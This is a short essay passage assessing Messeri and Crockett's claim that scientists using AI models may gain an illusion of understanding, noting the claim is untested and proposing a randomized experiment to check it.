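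The reply works best for a tool that does one well-tested job. Unlike a sequencer, a language model may both choose the question and write the conclusion, and nobody in the laboratory may have examined the reasoning in between. But Messeri and Crockett rely on general research about how people judge their own knowledge. They did not measure whether scientists who use AI understand their work less well, so their argument is a good reason to test for the problem but does not prove that it is widespread.

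The test would not be difficult. Researchers would all receive the same trial data, and a randomly chosen half could use a model. Everyone would then rate their own understanding, explain the result without help, and predict how it would change if, say, the sickest patients had dropped out. If the group with the model felt just as confident but predicted worse, they would have the illusion of understanding that Messeri and Crockett describe.
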